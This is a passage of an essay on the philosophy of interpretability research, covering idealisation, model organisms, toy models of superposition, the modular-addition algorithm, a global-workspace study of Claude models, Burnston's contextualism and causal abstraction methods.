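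Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) sorts idealisations by their purpose. Galilean idealisation makes a problem easy enough to solve, and scientists intend to remove it once they have better methods. Minimalist idealisation keeps only the factors that make the difference to a phenomenon, so more detail would not improve the model. In multiple-models idealisation, scientists keep several incompatible models because each is good for something different. Someone defending a Galilean model should therefore supply a more accurate one later, whereas someone defending a minimalist model should give evidence that the missing factors don't matter.

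Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that idealisation is a permanent part of science. In her account, people understand the world by grasping causal patterns, which are regularities in how one thing depends on another. These patterns hold over a limited range and have exceptions. Any real system has many of them at once, and a model can make one pattern visible by misrepresenting the others. On this view, an idealised account of a network does not need to be replaced by a full description, but whoever offers it should say which pattern it captures and where that pattern holds.

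Researchers who explain things by their parts idealise too. In *The idealization of causation in mechanistic explanation* (2015), the philosophers Alan Love and Marco Nathan argue that biologists routinely and intentionally misrepresent the causal relations among a mechanism's components. This conflicts with the usual rationale for mechanistic explanation, which is to represent accurately whatever makes a difference to the outcome. Love and Nathan compare the practice to population biology, where scientists regularly reason with simplified models. In interpretability, the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues similarly treat attention patterns as fixed, although in the real network those patterns depend on earlier activations.

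### Generalising from a specimen

*Explanation: A Mechanist Alternative* (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2005) describes how scientists can generalise without laws by working out a mechanism in one well-chosen case and then treating other cases as more or less similar to it, much as people recognise an unfamiliar bird by its resemblance to a typical one. Physiologists, for example, learned how nerve signals travel by studying a giant nerve fibre in squid. Many mammalian fibres differ in having an insulating sheath, and the signal jumps between the gaps in it. The squid mechanism is still the right starting point for explaining these fibres, as long as the explanation includes this difference.

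Philosophers disagree about what justifies generalising from the specimen studied to others. In *Model Organisms Are Not (Theoretical) Models* (2015), Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie contrast mathematical modelling with research on model organisms. Researchers who use equations to study predators and prey rely on explicit, known analogies between the equations and real populations, whereas those who study fruit flies extrapolate from them, often on the ground that flies and other animals share ancestors. Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli do count organisms such as the fruit fly as models, of a special type. In *What's So Special About Model Organisms?* (2011), they distinguish an organism's representational scope, the range of other organisms it stands for, from its representational target, the phenomenon researchers use it to study.

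Small networks can be used in both of Levy and Currie's ways. A small transformer trained on arithmetic has much the same design as a large one and learns by a similar procedure, so one might extrapolate from it as from a fly. But flies and mice inherited genes from a common ancestor, whereas two separately trained networks inherit nothing from each other. A network trained on artificial data with chosen properties is closer to the predator-prey equations, and its relevance depends on whether real data have those properties too. (In AI safety, "model organism" also has a narrower meaning, a network that researchers deliberately train to misbehave.)

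A model can support some conclusions even if it barely resembles the system it represents. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, discuss the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two types of token on a grid and let each one move if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours were of its own type. The tokens ended up in separate blocks. The model undermines the belief that segregation must result from strong prejudice, though it does not show how any real city became segregated. Suzuki and Sugawara call this a how-possibly explanation, as opposed to a how-actually explanation, which identifies the mechanism responsible. They apply the distinction to language models as evidence about human language, but it is just as useful for judging small networks as evidence about large ones.

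### More features than dimensions

Superposition was only a conjecture when Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out to learn whether a network could store more features than it has dimensions. Nobody knows for certain what the features of a real network are, so they invented some. An input x is a list of n numbers, each representing one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then recover it:

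h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. The network uses the transpose of W to recover the features. Training minimises the squared error of each feature weighted by its importance, so errors on important features add more to the loss.

With 20 features and five dimensions, a version of the model without the ReLU always stored the five most important features and ignored the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, beginning with the less important ones.

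The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, shows why. The network can either store the first feature and ignore the second, or store both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. If it stores both and only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the outputs are ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0. If only the second is active, at 0.6, then h = −0.6 and the outputs are 0 and 0.6. The outputs are exactly right in both cases. But if both features are active at these values, h = 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0, which are both wrong.

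Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active, and suppose the two features are equally important. The average loss from storing them as opposites is p²/3, since errors occur only when both are active. A network that ignores the second feature does best by always guessing that feature's average value, which gives an average loss of p/3 − p²/4.

| Chance that each feature is active | Loss from storing one feature | Loss from storing both as opposites |
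|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |

The two losses are equal at p = 4/7, or about 57%. A different arrangement is better on each side of that point, so the best solution changes abruptly. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a phase change in physics, such as water freezing. They varied the importance of the second feature as well as the sparsity, and saw sharp boundaries both in their calculations and in trained networks.

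This result depends on the ReLU. When only one feature is active, a feature stored in the opposite direction would otherwise produce a negative output, which counts as an error. The ReLU removes this negative interference by setting the output to zero.

### Triangles, pentagons and real networks

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured how much of a dimension each feature received. The measure is

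Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. The directions for "dog", "car" and "boat" used earlier to illustrate the sparse autoencoder were 120 degrees apart. Each therefore has a dot product of −0.5 with the other two and scores 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3.

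The scores could have fallen anywhere between 0 and 1, but they clustered at a few fractions that correspond to regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles (2/3), tetrahedra (3/4) and pentagons (2/5). Packing features with little interference resembles a physics problem in which electrons on a sphere repel one another and spread as far apart as possible.

Treating all features as identical is a Galilean idealisation, and the researchers began to remove it. They took five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions and made one rarer. The pentagon stretched at first, but when the feature was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. The network also gave perpendicular directions to features that tended to occur together, if there was room, and opposite directions to features that never occurred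 together.

In another experiment, the network had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with only 40 neurons. Each neuron handled one feature when the features were common, and several when they were very rare. At intermediate levels of rarity, the network contained both kinds of neuron, as InceptionV1 does. So a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a real network may be noisily imitating a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. The larger network does not exist, so this explanation relies on an idealised model of a whole system.

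The toy model is hard to dispute as a how-possibly explanation. It shows that a network can hold more features than it has dimensions, and researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI soon reproduced the basic results. This does not establish that it is also a how-actually explanation of polysemantic neurons in large networks. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition, and the mixture of single-meaning and polysemantic neurons, to carry over to those networks. They were much less sure about the geometry, which they thought might be partly peculiar to the toy model.

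In support, they observe that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. Those layers detect more specific things, such as floppy ears, which are rarer than edges, and the toy model implies that rarer features share neurons more. But the pattern in InceptionV1 was known before they built the model, so it is weaker support than a successful new prediction would be. Redwood's researchers also found that the phase boundaries looked quite different with other activation functions, which matters for GPT-2 because it uses a smoother function than ReLU. A minimalist defence of the model would therefore have to be about the existence of superposition, not the point at which it begins. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes a toy model with 1,000 features in which weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero, also changes the degree of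 superposition.

### From the toy model to sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues proposed three ways to deal with superposition. The first was to train networks without it. In the toy model this only takes a penalty on the activations of the hidden layer, but the penalty raises the loss. They expected the increase to be large in language models, which store information about many things that almost never come up. The second was to train the network as usual and find the feature directions afterwards by sparse coding. The third combined the first two by training networks whose superposition would be easier to undo.

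Bricken and colleagues took the second route a year later, using sparse autoencoders. Elhage and colleagues had already warned that this route would be a massive engineering project for the largest models, and that researchers would not know in advance how many features to look for.

An idealised toy model of a whole network motivated sparse autoencoders, the best-known method for finding small parts in language models. The toy model was itself an attempt to explain polysemantic neurons, which researchers had discovered by examining vision networks one neuron at a time. Chris Olah worked on both the vision research and the toy model. If real features are not sparse, or are not directions, the toy model does not apply to real networks, and sparse autoencoders lose much of their rationale.

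### Addition as rotation

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers this way, wrapping around at a prime p. They wanted to understand grokking, the late and sudden shift from memorising to generalising.

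Their main network used p = 113. After grokking it computed the sum in three steps:

1. For a handful of frequencies k, the network converts each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, at an angle proportional to a.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs according to the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
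3. The output weights give each possible answer c a logit proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), added up over the frequencies.

Millière and Buckner describe the network, without formulas, as treating each number as a rotation and performing one rotation after the other. The cosine in the third step is highest, at 1, when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which is true only when c is the right answer.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the answer is 1.

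| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(2π(8−c)/7) | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Total after adding frequency k = 2 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The right answer leads the runner-up by 0.38 with one frequency and by 1.60 with two. The second frequency moves around the circle twice as fast, so it gives low scores to the neighbours that scored close to the answer on the first. The second frequency matters more for larger primes. With p = 113 and a single frequency, the runner-up would score 0.998 against the right answer's 1.

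Nanda and colleagues had several types of evidence for this account. The weights and activations were periodic, and a few frequencies accounted for most of their variation. The map from the MLP neurons to the logits responded to only about ten directions, the cosine and sine of five frequencies. The neurons' activity along those directions was approximately a multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), as the second step requires. Ablation experiments also supported the account, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

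The network's weights only approximate sines and cosines, so the algorithm is an idealised description of them. In the most telling test, replacing parts of the network with the exact formulas never hurt performance and sometimes improved it. If the deviations from the formulas had been part of some further mechanism, removing them should have made performance worse. The improvement suggests that they were noise.

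Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could follow how it formed during training. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports that they saw the parts of the general solution form before the network's performance on new examples suddenly improved. The improvement came during a "cleanup" phase, when the memorised answers stopped obscuring the general solution. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) simplifies the account further by hypothesising that only two families of circuits matter for the loss, one that memorises and one that generalises.

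### Extending the example to multiplication

According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), multiplication modulo 113 at first looked like a different and messier problem than addition because researchers analysed it using the wrong frequencies. When they broke a trained network's weights into the frequencies that had worked for addition, they found all of them present instead of a few.

Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 when one counts modulo 7:

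| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 3 by 5, one adds their exponents, 1 and 5. The exponents return to 0 at 6, so the total is 0 and the answer is 3⁰ = 1, which is correct because 15 is one more than 14. These exponents are called discrete logarithms, and they turn multiplication into addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* reports that when the network is analysed in terms of them, a few frequencies again account for its representation of the numbers, and the neurons fall into clear groups.

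Exemplar reasoning works best in cases like this. Researchers knew from the solved case what to look for, and they could state exactly how the new one differed. The exponents start again at p − 1 instead of p, and zero, which can't be written as a power here, needs separate treatment. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) applies the trigonometric account to other modular problems, on the grounds that its network also has attention and that networks without attention can learn different algorithms. But all these problems are mathematically close to the original. Language has no equally exact description of a right answer, so researchers who extend the example to language have much less to check the comparison against.

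### A workspace in a large language model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a large network and look for a simple account of its overall organisation. Their exemplar is global workspace theory, which holds that the brain contains many specialised processors working in parallel and mostly outside awareness. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of the processors can read. The workspace can hold only a little information at a time. The researchers ask whether anything in Anthropic's Claude models plays a similar role, but take no position on whether the models have experiences.

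They begin with words that the model could say. Suppose someone slightly changes the residual stream at a middle layer and records how the stream at the last layer changes, at the same token and all later ones. For small changes the relation is approximately linear, so a matrix can describe it. The researchers average this matrix over many positions in 1,000 prompts and call the result J. For an activation h, the scores of all the words in the vocabulary are then

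scores = softmax(W_U · norm(Jh)),

where norm rescales the vector, W_U is the model's usual conversion from the stream to logits, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. This method, the Jacobian lens, also gives every token a direction. The direction for "spider" is the one that, on average, most directly disposes the model to say "spider" now or later. The J-space is the set of activations that one can build from a few of these directions, usually at most 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

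When a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else. The answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

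The method chooses directions for their effect on what the model says, so one might object that finding such an effect is unsurprising. Gurnee and colleagues accept this for verbal reports, but the use of unspoken steps in reasoning does not follow from the definition. In a fairer comparison, they found a direction for each hidden step without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer to match the swapped-in step on 61% of trials, even though that part typically carried only 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the outside part did so on 28% of trials, but on only 6% when they held the inside part at its original value, so most of the outside part's effect passed through the J-space.

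A workspace should also make the same information available for many purposes. In one test, the researchers used the same swap to replace "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answers for China. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked 76 times, or 101 times when their strength was doubled.

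### The same information in different roles

The workspace account is most useful where the role of a representation depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so a researcher who only recorded where the representation was active would have missed the difference.

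Similarly, the model can break lines of text at about the right width without any numbers appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked it how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping those in the forties for the corresponding ones in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke the line.

The account of the whole system helps explain these results, where a label such as "represents Spanish" does not, because it gives a general rule: information passes through the J-space when the model must report it or use it flexibly, and can otherwise take more specialised routes. The researchers removed most of the J-space's contents by deleting the ten strongest directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. The results roughly matched the rule. Performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice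 questions hardly fell, but accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to near zero under the heaviest version of the deletion. The model did much better at mathematics problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. Anthropic's summary for general readers says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which overstates a mixed pattern on fourteen tasks.

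The researchers also looked for signs of a workspace in the weights. MLP layers in the middle of the network amplify J-lens directions about ten times as much as random ones. In the workspace layers, 1% of the attention heads are especially good at copying these directions from token to token. When the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, it correctly named the planted concept 54% of the time. Disabling the copying heads reduced this to 9%, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

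### What the workspace account gets wrong on purpose

The lens treats everything after a given layer as one linear step that is the same in every context, although the real layers are nonlinear and their effect varies with context. Its vocabulary consists of single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present, but not how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues divide the network into an early region, a workspace that begins about a third of the way through, and a final region that prepares the output. In some models the borders are more gradual than this division implies, and the researchers placed the last border after looking at the data.

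Gurnee and colleagues also say where the comparison with the brain fails. They found no clearly separate processors. The brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back to earlier areas, whereas information in a transformer moves through the layers once for each token. They argue that a stack of layers can imitate a limited number of such loops, and that a model can go further by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Another difference is that a transformer can retrieve exact representations of earlier tokens, while human working memory fades within seconds.

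Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, questioned Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while the work was under way. They write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report changed partly in response to their questions.

These simplifications are deliberate, but they can still cause problems, as the failed swaps show. The "France" experiment worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them inside the workspace in directions that the lens does not capture. The first would limit what the account covers, while the second would only be a fault in the lens. If researchers could always blame the lens, no failed swap would count as evidence against the account, so they need a way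 to identify the workspace that does not rely on the lens alone. The distinction between flexible and automatic tasks has a similar weakness. It is clear for the tasks in the study, but the researchers cannot yet predict whether a given new task will need the J-space.

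## Positions between the two: functions that depend on context, and causal abstraction

In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston argues that we need not give up explaining a system by its parts just because a part does different jobs in different situations. In his view, changing functions rule out only one version of this strategy, which he calls atomism, and a more modest version is still viable. He writes about the brain, but his argument is about what it means to decompose a system, so it is also relevant to neural networks.

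### Atomism and the holist argument

Atomism combines two theses. The first, intrinsicality, is that one can state what a part does with little reference to the rest of the system. The second, priority, is that the functions of the parts explain the behaviour of the whole and never the reverse, so researchers should isolate the parts before they study how the parts interact. An atomist can accept that parts need suitable surroundings, as a muscle fibre can't move a hand if the hand is missing. But for an atomist, a change in the surroundings can only stop a part from working, not give it a different function.

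Atomism is attractive because it would make generalising easy. A researcher would need one list of parts and their functions, and every new behaviour would be a new combination of items on the list. The "periodic table of visual features" that Olah and colleagues imagined comes close to this ideal.

Holists think complex systems rule it out. Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein hold that reductionism needs parts whose properties do not depend on context, and that the brain has no such parts at the relevant level. Charles Rathkopf argues that in large interactive networks the explanation lies in global patterns of connection, such as the average distance between two nodes, and not in the nodes. Both positions allow that simpler systems can be decomposed. For complex ones, Burnston reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows:

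1. If a system is decomposable, each part has a function that does not depend on context.
2. In complex systems, the functions of parts do depend on context.
3. So complex systems are not decomposable, and explanations by parts fail for them.

Burnston accepts the second step but rejects the first. On his alternative, contextualism, a system is decomposable if one can say what each part does in a given context, and if the parts differ in how their functions vary across contexts. Two parts may each have several functions, as long as their functions differ in at least one context.

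### One brain area with several functions

Burnston's main example of a changing function is area MT, a region of the visual cortex. In the textbook account, its one function is to represent motion. Over about twenty years, experiments showed that its cells also respond to depth. These responses predict how far away an animal judges an object to be, and stimulating the cells changes the judgement. MT can represent either motion or depth without the other.

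An atomist would struggle to split MT into a motion part and a depth part, because 94% of its cells respond to both. Burnston doubts that a single function broad enough to cover motion, distance and the slant of surfaces would still distinguish MT from its neighbours, since "processes visual information", for example, is true of them all.

He also discusses how a group of cells might change function. Canolty and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys as they reached for a target or moved a computer cursor through an electrode implanted in the brain. The same cells took part in both tasks. Each cell's firing was related to a background electrical rhythm in the surrounding tissue, in one reliable way during reaching and another during cursor control. Burnston takes the cells to have two functions and thinks the rhythm helps to determine which one they perform.

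The motor example is less convincing than MT, because one could say the cells issue movement commands in both tasks. Burnston also concedes that most of the studies he cites are correlational. Some later experiments did intervene. In rats, for example, interrupting the synchrony between the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex impaired memory encoding.

He replies to Rathkopf that researchers use global measures to decompose systems. In one set of studies, people learned their way around a virtual town and then answered questions about where shops were or the order in which they had visited them. The medial temporal lobe was the most central region in the network for both kinds of question. The researchers took this as evidence that the region has its own function, coordinating the other regions, and so used a global measure to support a claim about one part.

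### Functions that stay the same

Other philosophers are invariantists about at least some functions. David Barack argues that some functions stay the same even when performance varies. For example, a water pump delivers less water through a narrow pipe than a wide one, and none if the pipe is blocked, but it would be odd to say that its function had changed each time.

Whether a network component is more like the pump or MT depends on whether one description of it can be both constant and specific. The name mover heads in GPT-2 small have such a description. Their effect on the output varies, since they write "Mary" in one sentence and "John" in another, but "copies the name it attends to" is true of them in both cases and false of most other heads. If the best constant description of a part were "helps to predict the next word", invariantism would be true of that part but useless, and contextualism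 would be more informative.

### Generalisation or a list of cases

Contextualism makes functions relative to contexts, so it could reduce an explanation to a list of what a head does in each set of prompts. Burnston considers the worry that his view leaves only a "hodgepodge of single cases", and answers that generalisations remain but researchers have to discover how far each one reaches. For example, MT represents depth whether or not the object is moving, so a researcher who knows this can predict MT's response to a new moving object. The aim is to separate the changes of context that alter a function from those that don't.

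This works only if researchers can identify a context without first looking at what the part does in it. Otherwise they could rescue any failed claim by declaring a new context. Burnston's partial safeguard is to assume that a known function carries over to a new situation until an experiment shows a change that the existing description can't account for. That makes each claim testable, but it sets no limit on how many exceptions researchers can add to a description before they should abandon it.

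Andreas Hüttemann and Alan Love raise the related difficulty that a mechanism's organisation may depend on earlier events, which depend on still earlier ones, so that no boundary around the mechanism is justified. Burnston treats whether there is such a boundary as an empirical question. For instance, research could find that the brain resets at certain points between tasks.

Silberstein objects that mechanists who accept all this have given up what was distinctive about their view and now differ from holists only in vocabulary. Burnston, in *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, responds that context-sensitivity is compatible with explanation by parts as long as researchers can find the mechanisms that detect the context and reorganise the system accordingly, which may turn out not to be possible.

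The indirect-object circuit meets this condition on a small scale, because Wang and colleagues found that the name movers copy one name rather than another because of heads that detect the repeated name. Unlike a list of cases, an account that includes those heads applies to sentences nobody has tested.

### Causal abstraction

Unlike contextualism, causal abstraction offers a way to check that a part has a given function in a given context, as long as someone can write the proposed explanation as an algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add x and y, then add z. The hypothesis is that the network does the same, and that one location inside it holds the partial sum S = x + y.

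The test compares an intervention on the algorithm with a matching intervention on the network:

1. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm computes S = 3 and outputs 6.
2. On the source input (4, 5, 6), it computes S = 9 and outputs 15.
3. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base input again but sets S to 9. It outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
4. The researcher runs the network on the source input, stores the activation at the chosen location, and copies it into a run on the base input. If that location holds S, the network should also output 12.

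This procedure is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with an exact prediction of the output. Here the predicted output, 12, is the correct answer to neither input, so the test is more demanding than checking whether the output moves towards 15.

One swap is not enough, however. Each number in the source is 3 higher than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them adds 6. A location that held x + z or y + z would also give 12. A different source, such as (5, 4, 8), has the same partial sum of 9 but separates the hypotheses:

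| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (5, 4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 10 |
| y | 9 | 8 |
| z | 9 | 11 |
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 13 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 17 |

Geiger and Lu's team therefore require the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs, and they require a similar check on the location that is supposed to hold z. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the two agree on 170 of 200 swaps, the accuracy is 85%.

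The method can distinguish networks that work differently. Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words such as "every", "no" and "not". A network based on BERT, an early transformer, was right on about 88% of the hardest test examples, and an older type of network was right on 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT network had partly adopted the tree-like structure of the logical rules behind the data, but revealed no such structure in the other network.

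### Alignments

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop the general theory. The high-level model is a set of variables with rules for computing each from the others. An alignment assigns every variable its own group of network parts and translates the values of those parts into a value of the variable. Parts that belong to no variable are ignored. Let i be an intervention on the network, ω(i) the corresponding intervention on the high-level model, and τ the translation from network states to model states. The model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention under consideration,

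τ(network after i) = model after ω(i).

So intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening.

Building an alignment involves dropping some parts, merging others into a single variable, and merging values that make no relevant difference. Merging values requires choosing the right level of detail. In a philosopher's example, someone trains a bird to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson target, "red" describes the cause better than "crimson", because the bird would have pecked at a scarlet target too.

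The variables need not line up with neurons. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that the partial sum lies along the direction r = (0.6, 0.8). The base run gives the activation (2, 1) and the source run gives (9, 2). Their components along r, found by taking dot products, are 2 and 7. To swap the partial sum alone, the researcher adds the difference along r:

(2, 1) + (7 − 2) × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5).

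The new activation has the source's component along r and keeps the base run's values in all directions perpendicular to r. Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the directions until swaps along them produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it on the Llama language models and concludes that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts by base-10 addition.

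Causal abstraction therefore connects the two strategies. The algorithm can be an idealised account of how a whole system solves a task, and the alignment ties it to particular internal parts. If the accuracy is 100%, the algorithm is an abstraction within the tested range. Otherwise it is an idealisation, and the accuracy shows how often it is wrong.

### Adding three numbers in GPT-2 small

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the addition test on a real language model, GPT-2 small. They trained it further until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, then tested the seven hypotheses in the table above at each of its twelve layers.

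Up to layer 4, the model kept the three numbers separate. At layer 11, only the hypothesis that it had computed the complete sum fitted. Between those layers, no partial sum fitted well on every input. The best was x + y, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has processed x but not z when it reaches y.

The hypothesis of a complete sum, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model, was perfectly accurate at every layer, including those where the network had not yet added anything. If the swapped directions carry everything about the source that matters, the network will answer the source's question whether it has computed the sum or only stored the three numbers. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network has computed the sum at that layer.

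The mixed results in the middle layers suggest that the network is in different computational states for different inputs. Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine several algorithms and choose among them according to the input. If none fits an input, they assign it a model with no intermediate steps, which is always accurate but explains nothing. They measure faithfulness by interchange-intervention accuracy, and strength by the number of inputs explained by models that do have intermediate steps. Increasing one generally reduces the other.

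This is a measurable form of contextualism and has the same weakness. A combined model that assigns each input to whichever algorithm fits it is close to a list of individual cases. It becomes a generalisation if someone can predict, before running the swaps, which inputs each algorithm will fit.

### When any algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search looks for directions, so it assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the assumption, when an alignment may bend and fold the space of activations in any reversible way. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task, under these further conditions:

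- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation would produce any given output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

Roughly, if an activation still contains the whole input, a flexible enough map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and produce an activation that makes later layers output the answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

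Sutter and colleagues supported this with experiments on language models of four sizes from the Pythia family. They tested a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task. Its one intermediate variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB, as in "A and B … A gave to B", or ABBA. Only the two larger models learn the task. Yet with a non-linear map, the algorithm reached 100% accuracy on models of every size before any training, when their weights were still random and they could not do the task.

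The maps did not fit every algorithm tested. In a separate task, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, equal or unequal. An algorithm that copied the first object stayed at around 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to their map's limited capacity. So the theorem covers any algorithm, but a researcher with a particular map and limited data can't make all of them fit.

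Sutter and colleagues agree that the problem does not arise if only linear maps are allowed. But the result of every test would then depend on an assumption about how networks store information, and there is evidence that some concepts are not stored linearly. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a researcher who allows only linear maps will miss those concepts, while one who allows any map will find whatever algorithm they look for.

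The theorem also shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map as an extreme form of overfitting. The maps they trained were accurate on held-out examples, which weakens this reply, but those examples were of the same kind as the training data. A test on new sentence structures would be harder to pass.

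A better defence is to compare maps of equal complexity on trained and untrained networks. In the largest Pythia model, an elaborate map succeeded at every stage of training. Simpler maps succeeded only later, and linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained and could do the task. Since the method was the same throughout, the difference comes from the network. Researchers who trained small classifiers to read information out of activations faced a similar trade-off between complexity and accuracy, and never agreed on how to settle it. A reported accuracy therefore means little without the type of map used and the score for an untrained network.

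### Carrying a finding to new conditions

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask more generally what researchers can justifiably conclude from an experiment on a network. They want researchers to state, for every claim, the exact quantity it is about, the interventions that define that quantity, and the alternative hypotheses that the evidence can't distinguish, which they call an equivalence class. For example, swapping (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) leaves x + y, x + z and y + z in one class, but swapping in (5, 4, 8) separates them.

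Joshi and colleagues also sort claims by the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Take a model that refuses harmful requests. On the lowest rung, a researcher shows that certain activations predict refusal. On the middle rung, the researcher shows that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses across the prompts tested. On the top rung, the researcher claims that a certain change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt that it answered. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues insist that a researcher making a top-rung claim must specify what stays fixed between runs, even though a network can be run twice on the same prompt.

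A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The study attributes this to unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings. For example, "encodes" may be meant as a causal claim or may just be the field's usual wording.

Transportability is the part of causal inference that deals with carrying an effect from one setting to another. Suppose that ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 3 on short prompts and by 1 on long ones (the figures are invented). If 80% of the tested prompts are short, the average effect is

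0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6.

In a new setting where only 20% of prompts are short, the prediction is

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4.

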